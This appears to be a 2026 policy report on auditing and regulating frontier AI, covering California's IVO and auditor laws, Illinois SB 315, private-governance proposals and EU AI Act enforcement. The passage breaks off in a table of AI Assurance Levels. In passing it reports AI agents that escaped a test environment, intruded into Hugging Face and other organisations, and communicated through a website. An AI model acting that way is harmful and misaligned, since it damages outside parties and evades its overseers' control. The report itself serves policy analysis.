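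Conflicting state laws are a nuisance and a reason for a federal law, but they do little to justify self-policing. The accord displaces no state rules, so the companies still have to deal with all of them. Butler suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own. Schruers also asks what an AI audit would measure and against what standard. The accord's auditors will face that question first, and it needs an answer before audits become compulsory.

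Some opponents fear that regulation would entrench the largest developers, because they can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't. The bills' high thresholds are meant to avoid this. The June draft's heaviest duties would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and a small company that builds products on someone else's model would escape them, though its supplier might pass on the costs or change the terms of use. But self-policing can entrench large companies too. Under the accord, six of the biggest technology companies will meet to write safety standards that smaller competitors, who have no seat at the meetings, may have to follow.

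## California's independent verification organizations

Under the White House accord, each developer hires an outside auditor, but no federal agency decides who is qualified to be one. California became the first state to regulate AI auditors on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organizations (IVOs), the kind of auditor that the June federal draft would license, though developers don't have to hire them. The original idea for IVOs was more ambitious, but the Legislature removed most of it before passing the bill.

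### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, who now teaches AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in a 2023 paper. A government would license several private regulators in the same field. Each company would have to hire one but could choose which and switch later. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and Hadfield and Clark expected this competition to produce better methods of checking, including some that use AI.

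Hadfield and Freedman later argued, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, that officials lack the technical knowledge to govern AI alone and companies lack the democratic authority. Under their proposal, government would choose the outcomes, for example on biological risk, child safety or models that copy themselves, and licensed verifiers would design and run the tests. Government could withdraw a licence if a verifier had misled it or lost its independence, or if new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete.

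The outcomes are hard to measure. A government can count car accidents or measure a chimney's emissions, but a frontier model might cause no disaster for years and then cause a terrible one. Officials would therefore have to rely on the verifiers' own tests to estimate the risk, and they could not easily tell a good verifier from a bad one by its results.

Hadfield and Freedman's best precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. It shows that private regulation can work when a public agency supervises it. But brokers can't switch to a rival regulator, so the example is little evidence about whether competition between regulators is a good idea.

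### Ball's safe harbour

Dean Ball proposes a voluntary version of this system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies, which would write their own safety standards. A developer could apply to one of them for a certificate and would then be audited every year. In return, it would get a safe harbour from tort liability, which would protect it from being sued for compensation when other people caused harm by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

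Ball thinks lawsuits are a bad way to govern this kind of misuse. Courts usually ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and almost any misuse of a machine built to match human intelligence is foreseeable. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the safety rules, in whatever order the cases arrived. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, noting that people who lose money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company.

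The comparison helps Ball's case less than it seems to. As he acknowledges, many of the industries that enjoy this protection from lawsuits are among the most heavily regulated in the country. They must obey public rules, whereas a certified AI developer would get similar protection by volunteering to follow private ones.

However, the safe harbour would not cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights law, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball's examples of such harm include a model that escapes from a secure environment inside the company and harms outsiders, so OpenAI could not have relied on the safe harbour after the Hugging Face breach. Ball would also accept a version that covers only smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage.

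### Would developers choose the most lenient auditor?

A company that can choose its regulator has an incentive to pick a lenient one. Ball's main safeguard against this is a collective penalty. If the commission finds that a private certifier has been negligent, it can revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer the certifier approved loses its legal protection. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

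A simple model shows when this threat works. Suppose a developer saves *s* dollars a year by using a lenient certifier. Its legal protection is worth *V* dollars, and *p* is the yearly chance that the lenient certifier will lose its licence. If a strict certifier never loses its licence, the developer will prefer the strict one only when

*pV* > *s*

Now suppose the lenient certifier has *n* clients, each with an independent chance *q* of causing serious harm in a given year. If at least one of them does, the commission revokes the licence with probability *r*. Then

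*p* = *r* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

As an illustration, if a certifier has five clients, each with a 2 percent chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent. If the commission revokes the certifier's licence in half of such cases, *p* is about 5 percent. The risk of losing legal protection worth $100 million would then outweigh a saving of up to $4.8 million a year. If *r* stays the same, adding clients makes the lenient certifier riskier, as Ball intends.

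But *r* probably won't stay the same. There are few frontier developers, and if five of them shared a certifier, revoking its licence would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits. A commission might hesitate, just as the EU extended its deadlines when medical devices were about to lose their certificates. If the chance of revocation fell to one in ten, a developer would gain by choosing the lenient certifier whenever it saved more than about $1 million. The threat of revocation is therefore least believable when most developers have chosen the same lax certifier. Fines, or a ban on taking new clients, would be easier to impose.

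The earlier evidence on auditors also gives reason to worry. S&P's bond ratings rose after it began charging the companies it rated, and in Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly once factories could no longer choose or pay them. Ball adds some protections against conflicts of interest, such as making a certifier's staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of the staff come from the industry. These would help, but certifiers would still need AI companies as customers.

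### Weaker courts and a weaker state

In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht worries that the scheme would discourage legislators from fixing liability law, because a safe harbour attracts developers only if they fear being sued. If legislators made the law clearer and fairer to responsible companies, fewer developers would want the protection.

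This is a good objection to Ball's version but a weaker one to Hadfield's. Hadfield and Freedman want clear liability rules, partly because insurers can't price AI risk without them. They also expect developers to have other reasons to hire a verifier, such as cheaper insurance or access to government contracts.

Leicht also fears that officials would lose touch with the technology if private bodies did all the work. The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX supports this concern. Licensing private verifiers doesn't have to lead to this, and Leicht accepts private governance if the state builds its own expertise at the same time. But legislators may be tempted to fund only the licensing, because it costs less than building that expertise.

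Finally, nobody in the scheme can stop a dangerous release. A private body can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but the developer can still release its model and defend itself in court if it is sued. Leicht compares this to the credit rating agencies, whose failures came under serious scrutiny only after the 2008 crisis. Hadfield and Freedman's version could avoid this problem because it would allow governments to require verification before a model is sold.

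### SB 53 and its missing audits

California first tried to require audits directly. After Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, the Legislature passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

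These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it could imminently kill or seriously injure someone.

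An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have had access to any material it reasonably needed to check whether the developer was following its own safety plan, and the results would have gone to the attorney general. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says this requirement was removed, among several other changes, to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any.

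They also narrowed the definition of an incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other categories include catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer in certain dangerous ways, but a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not fall under any of them.

Other California bills, including bills on chatbots and health care, also repeatedly lost their audit requirements. One explanation appears in a letter opposing AB 1405, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, clear standards and a duty of confidentiality, and to face consequences for misconduct. These demands are reasonable, whatever the groups' motives, and they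 gave legislators a reason to regulate auditors before requiring audits.

### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 was originally about how long occupational therapists should keep their records. In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney turned it into the first bill based on private AI governance. Fathom, a policy organisation that Freedman co-founded, sponsored the bill. Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal. The bill then went through several versions, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves.

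| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | What certification or an audit would do for a developer in court |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | The attorney general | Provide a defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| Second AI version, 2025 | The attorney general | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise |
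| January 2026 | A new state commission | Nothing specified |
| June 2026 | A commission that also writes standards for AI audits | Nothing specified |
| Final law, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case |

The first version was close to Ball's proposal. Under it, an injured person could have lost a case simply because a private body had certified the model. The second was fairer, since the person could still have won by showing that the developer had been careless. Both would have let private bodies certify models and revoke certificates.

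The June version moved closer to public regulation. The commission would have written a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for developers that wanted to show they exceeded the minimum. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced standard.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, arguing that no seven people could have enough expertise to judge AI standards in fields as different as medicine, finance and transport. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber also complained that the bill left unclear whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, which provides for public notice, public comment and court review. TechNet, another business association, feared that California would add to a patchwork of conflicting standards. Ohio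 was considering its own IVO bill, and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme.

The procedural complaint was sound, because an informal standard can become compulsory in practice if courts and customers rely on it. The argument about expertise was weaker, because the seven commissioners could have hired staff and set up expert groups, as the committee suggested. And standards that take many years to write would suit frontier AI badly, since the models change every few months. TechNet's concern about patchworks is, again, mainly a reason for a federal law.

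The final law requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria for approving independent verification organizations. The agency must draw on existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not create a commission or have the state write safety standards. The Senate approved this version 37 to 0 on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

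California therefore adopted much less than Hadfield and Clark had proposed. The state doesn't set outcomes, and companies don't have to choose a regulator. Designation as an IVO is more like a professional qualification than a licence to regulate. Each applicant proposes its own tests and measures, and the agency judges whether the applicant is competent and independent.

### What the laws require of auditors

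An IVO must employ people with enough technical expertise and manage its conflicts of interest. The company it assesses can pay it at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report, though the developer can still hire a different IVO the next year.

The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, covering problems such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company.

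AB 1405 applies to a wider group. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules for registered auditors:

- They can't audit a company if a financial or other interest would be likely to affect their judgement, although a reasonable fee doesn't count as such an interest.
- They can't audit systems they helped to design or run.
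- They can't assign someone to an audit who had significant responsibility for its subject at the company within the past 12 months.
- Individual auditors can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.
- They must keep their records for at least ten years, and they can't punish employees who report misconduct.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company they had audited for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit is over. An auditor who hopes to work at a frontier developer, where salaries are very high, may therefore still want to make a good impression on it during the audit.

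The auditor must give the company a signed report explaining what the auditor examined, what was wrong and how the company could fix it. The report must also identify any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, as METR did voluntarily after the Hugging Face breach. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish an audit report or send it to the state. By contrast, a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 calls for evaluators to publish their own reviews of a developer's risk reports, with few restrictions beyond protecting confidential information.

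Supervision of the auditors is also fairly weak. The agency may investigate after someone reports a violation, and it can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The law doesn't provide for routine inspections like those the PCAOB carries out at accounting firms. It treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules as meeting its independence and reporting requirements, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accounting firms' expertise in checking internal controls doesn't necessarily qualify them to judge a frontier model.

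The registry's cost may also be a problem. The state agency expected an earlier version to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees can't exceed the cost of running the registry, but they could still be high if they had to cover most of it. If 100 auditors split a $5 million annual bill equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. Large accounting firms could afford that more easily than small non-profits.

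The definition of a covered audit leaves another gap, because it covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 safety framework would probably qualify. Testing whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack might not, so organisations that mainly do such tests may never have to register.

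The rules also cover money and jobs more than access. Neither law gives evaluators a right to enter a company. Nor does either law protect them if a developer ends the relationship after a critical report, although evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, that they fear this.

### What an audit is worth in court

Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit before building, selling or using an AI system, but SB 813 offers a small legal incentive to get one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit carried out under "a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

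According to a law-firm summary published by Mondaq, the meaning of this rule is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. A court may first have to decide which standards count, because the final law no longer has the state write any. The rule also refers to an audit having taken place, but doesn't mention whether the company passed.

In practice, the audit's findings will probably matter a good deal in court. A company that hired a competent auditor and fixed the problems could use the report to show that it had been careful. If the company ignored the warnings, the injured person's lawyers would want to show the jury the same report. Companies therefore have good reason to act on an audit, but a cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to commission one.

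Demand for IVOs may at first come from insurers and investors who want audits. The six companies that signed the White House accord have also promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, but California won't have approved any IVOs by then, so the companies will have to choose auditors without the state's help.

### Earlier deadlines, and compulsory audits in Illinois

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. SB 813 gave it until 1 January 2028 to publish the rules for becoming an IVO, and the order moved this deadline to 1 May 2027. AB 1405 gave it until 1 January 2029 to open the register of auditors. The order moved that deadline to 2027, although Mondaq's summary gives the date as 1 May in one place and 1 December in another. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

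The earlier dates are useful only if the agency can find people who know how to judge an AI auditor. Newsom's successor could also cancel the order after he leaves office in January 2027, and the dates in the laws would then apply again.

Illinois has taken the opposite approach. In May 2026 its legislature passed SB 315, which resembles SB 53 but requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it, and by July Governor J. B. Pritzker had indicated that he would sign it. According to the July 2026 committee analysis, the developer would have to give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor would report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important failures and assess the company's internal controls. The attorney general and the state's emergency management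 agency could see the full report, and the developer would have to publish a summary.

The Illinois bill would therefore give auditors the access and guaranteed customers they lack in California. But the committee's summary mentions no system for licensing auditors, and developers would still hire their own auditors. The bill would require auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The audits would also mainly test whether a company has obeyed the law and followed its own framework, so a weak framework could pass, as weak controls could under the accord.

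A developer could hire a California-approved IVO for its Illinois audit, and SB 813 directs the California agency to accept similar audits where possible to avoid duplicate work. This would reduce the fragmentation that TechNet fears, unless Congress overrides the states' audit rules first.

### The November 2026 proposals

In his September order, Newsom also requested recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures. He asked whether IVOs should work inside frontier companies and check their safety frameworks and risk assessments, whether developers should have a government-verified "kill switch", and whether they should have to report any loss of control over a model.

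The resulting state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes a much stronger system than the one California has enacted. Its main proposals are:

- mandatory safety standards, with independent verification;
- licences that the state can revoke;
- evaluators assigned to developers by the state;
- incident reports within 48 hours;
- emergency shutdown of dangerous systems.

Together, the first three proposals would restore much of what SB 813 lost and add state assignment of evaluators, which neither Hadfield and Clark nor Ball had suggested. In their schemes, companies choose among competing private regulators. If the state assigned the evaluators, they would have no reason to become lenient to win customers. They would also have less fear of losing access, because a developer could not invite somebody friendlier next time. But evaluators would compete less, so the state would have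 to notice when one was doing poor work or using outdated methods. As in Gujarat, the law would also have to make companies let the assigned evaluators in.

A 48-hour deadline would be much shorter than SB 53's usual 15 days. Early reports are often incomplete, but developers could correct them later, as SB 53 already allows. The deadline's effect would depend partly on when the 48 hours begin. If they began at discovery, the deadline would not have made OpenAI notice the Hugging Face attack sooner, but it might have made the company tell the Australian government earlier. The definition of an incident would also have to cover cases where nobody is hurt.

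Emergency shutdown is the most difficult of these powers for a single state to use. A complete shutdown of a model would affect users all over the country, and the federal government might well challenge California's right to order it. Officials would also need to understand the system well enough to know whether a shutdown would stop the danger and what else would stop working. A developer's own auditor would be a poor choice to make that decision, so California would need its own technical staff.

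None of this was law in early December 2026. SB 813 expressly leaves audits voluntary, so the Legislature would have to pass a new law to make them compulsory. It finished its last session at the end of August, before the report came out, and a new two-year session was due to begin in December. Any bill that passes will go to Newsom's successor.

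## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

California has yet to make outside checks on frontier AI compulsory. The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. Its rules on general-purpose AI apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act states developers' duties broadly, and a code of practice explains in more detail how to meet them. This arrangement, with a code written privately or jointly, is called co-regulation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to investigate and fine developers through its AI Office.

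### Which models the Act covers

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give information to companies that build on their models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay.

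The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Commission can designate other models with a comparable impact, using criteria such as measured capabilities, the number of users and access to tools. The EU could therefore cover a widely used model that falls below the computing threshold.

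The threshold may also cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the heavier duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, take capabilities into account, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, the AI Office will have to divide its attention between the few most dangerous models and many ordinary ones.

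### Who wrote the code and who signed it

The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, universities and government to chair the drafting of the code. They spent nine months on it and revised the text several times after comments from developers, civil society groups and other specialists. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers had their own workshops, though the chairs also planned extra ones for civil society. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

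Signing the code is voluntary. It gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still investigate and fine developers that sign. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office also promised to work closely with providers in the first year, particularly those that adhered to the code.

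A developer that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties and must show that it meets them by other adequate means. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have either signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Finding another way is probably more work for both sides, because the developer has to justify its own method and the AI Office has to assess it without a common template.

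Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta did not sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### What a signatory promises

A signatory must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and the manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier requires.

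A developer may release a model only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable, after allowing a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. It must also justify this conclusion in a report to the AI Office and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

Most of this resembles the frameworks that leading developers already publish voluntarily. Each company still chooses the tiers and makes the decision, so two companies could accept quite different levels of risk. The main change is that companies must now explain their choices to an authority that can punish them. The AI Office does not have to approve a model before its release, so it has less control over the release of frontier AI than the FDA has over the sale of a heart valve.

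### When outsiders must test a model

The code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model.
- The developer can't find qualified evaluators after making reasonable efforts.

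The exception for similar models makes sense for small updates, which would otherwise take up scarce specialists' time. It shouldn't cover a model much more capable than any before it, because the comparison depends partly on test scores. But the code accepts as a reference any model that was on the market before July 2025, even if no outsider ever tested it, provided the developer knows it well enough and there is no other reason to doubt its safety.

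The exception for a lack of evaluators is more worrying, because qualified people are so few that a developer in a hurry may be able to say truthfully that nobody suitable was free. The EU could address this by having its own staff do the testing. An early draft of the code said that either the AI Office or private evaluators could test models before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

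The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer, and free from its control in reaching conclusions. This doesn't obviously rule out the developer paying the evaluator. An evaluator with many customers might not depend financially on any of them, but one that gets most of its income from a single developer probably would. The developer chooses its evaluators, so it is the first to judge whether they are independent, although the AI Office can question that judgement later.

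After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement also has an exception for models similar to a safe reference model. A developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. METR had much weaker protection when it investigated the Hugging Face breach, but the code's terms apply to models on the market, so they would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of that attack.

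### What the AI Office can demand

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which the AI Office exercises:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.
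- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can also be fined for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. Commission officials can interview company staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

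The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), whose rules for evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, gives the Commission unusually strong powers. It can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers it runs on, and can demand at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the examiners are doing, which makes it harder for the provider to prepare answers to their tests. Neither Britain's AISI nor METR has any comparable right.

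When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months, and any owners, staff or resources the two share. The provider can object to the expert but can't choose a replacement. These are good safeguards against the conflicts of interest found in private audits, but they may also count against some of the most experienced evaluators, who learned by working with developers. The Commission can appoint members of its own scientific panel directly, which may help when private specialists are too closely connected to the industry.

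In urgent cases, the Commission can order temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs some initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. Before fining a provider, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission began with formal requests for information. Mätzler dates the first of these to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Those companies had also stayed out of informal talks with the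 AI Office, so a formal request was a reasonable next step.

The Commission was also dealing with the summer's security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their models' intrusions into other organisations before disclosing them publicly, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used a German website to communicate with one another, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). But OpenAI filed no formal report on a May incident involving the software library RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

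In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received them because the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these were new requests or the ones from August, which covered the same subjects.

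According to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, the EU had sent more than 30 requests by October, the only formal enforcement steps it was known to have taken against model providers. A spokesman said the requests had already made companies hand over information, but he wouldn't give details. A few months is too short to judge a regulator by its fines, but Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early enforcement, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

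### Models that are still in testing

The Commission may not have clear authority over the kind of incident that has worried it most. The AI Act is largely a product law, built around the point when a company puts a product on the market, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel says there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

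The Commission says providers must control systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. It also says it can enforce the Act during testing if a loss of control affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules leave research and testing uncovered. They are also unhappy that the EU shelved a plan to make it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

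The code helps here because its signatories explicitly promised to manage risks during development as well as after release. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept those promises. That would be easier than arguing about the meaning of "placing on the market", but it is a weaker basis for action because the code is voluntary. The Commission would still have to show that a company had broken the Act, and the approach would not work against Meta, which did not sign the code.

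Pandit also points out that a provider can respond to an order by shutting down one model and using another. Restricting a model the company has already abandoned achieves little. An order to change how the company runs its tests, for example by limiting agents' access to the internet, would do more to prevent another incident.

### Staff and scientific advisers

The AI Office has about 125 employees, after announcing 38 extra positions in July. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. The number of current staff who can test a frontier model isn't publicly known. The drafters praised the staff's ability but said constant deadlines left nobody free to follow where the technology was heading. They recommended copying Britain's AISI, which approaches specialists directly, hires quickly and pays well above normal government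 rates.

Since 1 June 2026 the Commission has also had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to The Next Web, the panel can issue an alert about a specific risk from a model, which allows the Commission to begin using its investigative powers, and a third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand documents. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the lead scientific adviser. The panel gives the AI Office access to experts it might not be able to hire, but part-time advisers can't replace a permanent team that tests every major release.

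Employees of AI companies can also report problems confidentially through a new whistleblower tool. A similar tool could have helped Boeing's designees when their managers dismissed their concerns about MCAS.

Even a larger staff would face political limits. It took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export orders, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. The same official said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. A threat to close the EU market is credible only if Europe is willing to do without the product. Donald Trump has also threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

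### Separate rules for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems. These are mostly systems used for sensitive purposes, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who can get a loan, and the rules depend more on the purpose than on the power of the underlying model.

| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What brings them under the rules | Computing power or designation by the Commission | Their intended use, or their role in a regulated product |
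| Who checks before sale | The developer, with outside evaluators if it has signed the code and no exception applies | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometric systems and regulated products |
| Main enforcer | The AI Office | Mostly national authorities |
| When the rules become enforceable | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 for most; 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products |

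Under Article 43, most providers of AI systems for hiring, credit, education and similar uses assess their own compliance. A provider of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, may also do so if it fully applies official European standards, but otherwise must use a notified body. AI in a product that EU law already regulates goes through that product's usual assessment, which may also involve a notified body. No notified body examines a frontier model itself, even if the model is far more capable than the systems these bodies examine.

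The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in an amending law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates. The European Commission said that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems with implementation. The delay gives notified bodies more time to prepare, which would have helped with medical devices, but until the rules apply, people applying for jobs and loans lack the protection the rules would give them.

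### Did industry write its own rules?

Critics of the code have some good evidence. Developers had special access to the drafting process and can refuse to sign, and those that sign decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Many of the duties also depend on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", which a company's lawyers can interpret in its favor. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may learn little about how they made their decisions.

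But independent experts led the drafting, and the code contains duties that a company would be unlikely to choose for itself. For example, a company must let evaluators test a version of its model without the usual safeguards and publish what they find. Meta's refusal to sign is weaker evidence that the code is demanding, since a company might also refuse because the rules are badly written. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

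That clarity helps an enforcer. The Act requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risk, which almost any developer with a safety programme could claim to do. With the code, the AI Office can ask for the tiers, the safety margin, the evaluators' qualifications and the reasons for release, and check whether the company did what it said. Its questions in August about security, outside evaluation and monitoring closely match parts of the safety chapter. A legislature would have had trouble writing rules this detailed, or changing them quickly enough.

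Industry therefore kept the most important decision, how much risk the public should bear, even though it did not write the rules. The AI Office can challenge a company's judgment only if it understands the model well enough to form its own. Otherwise its staff will mostly check whether the reports are complete, much as American nuclear inspectors did before Three Mile Island. The drafters recommended regular reviews of the code, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. By then the AI Office should have enough reports from different developers to see how far their ideas of acceptable risk differ, and whether the EU should start setting some of the limits itself.

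## Proposals that tie oversight to capability

Under the EU's code, each developer sets its own capability tiers and chooses the safeguards for each. In 2026 researchers and developers proposed ways for outsiders or the state to make the checks stricter as models become more capable. They disagree about who should do the checking and whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

### AI Assurance Levels

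Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell how far to trust an auditor's report. Two auditors can both report finding nothing wrong, even if one spent three weeks sending questions to a model and the other spent two years inside the company.

| Level | Time needed | What the auditor can see | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside, with some safety filters off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
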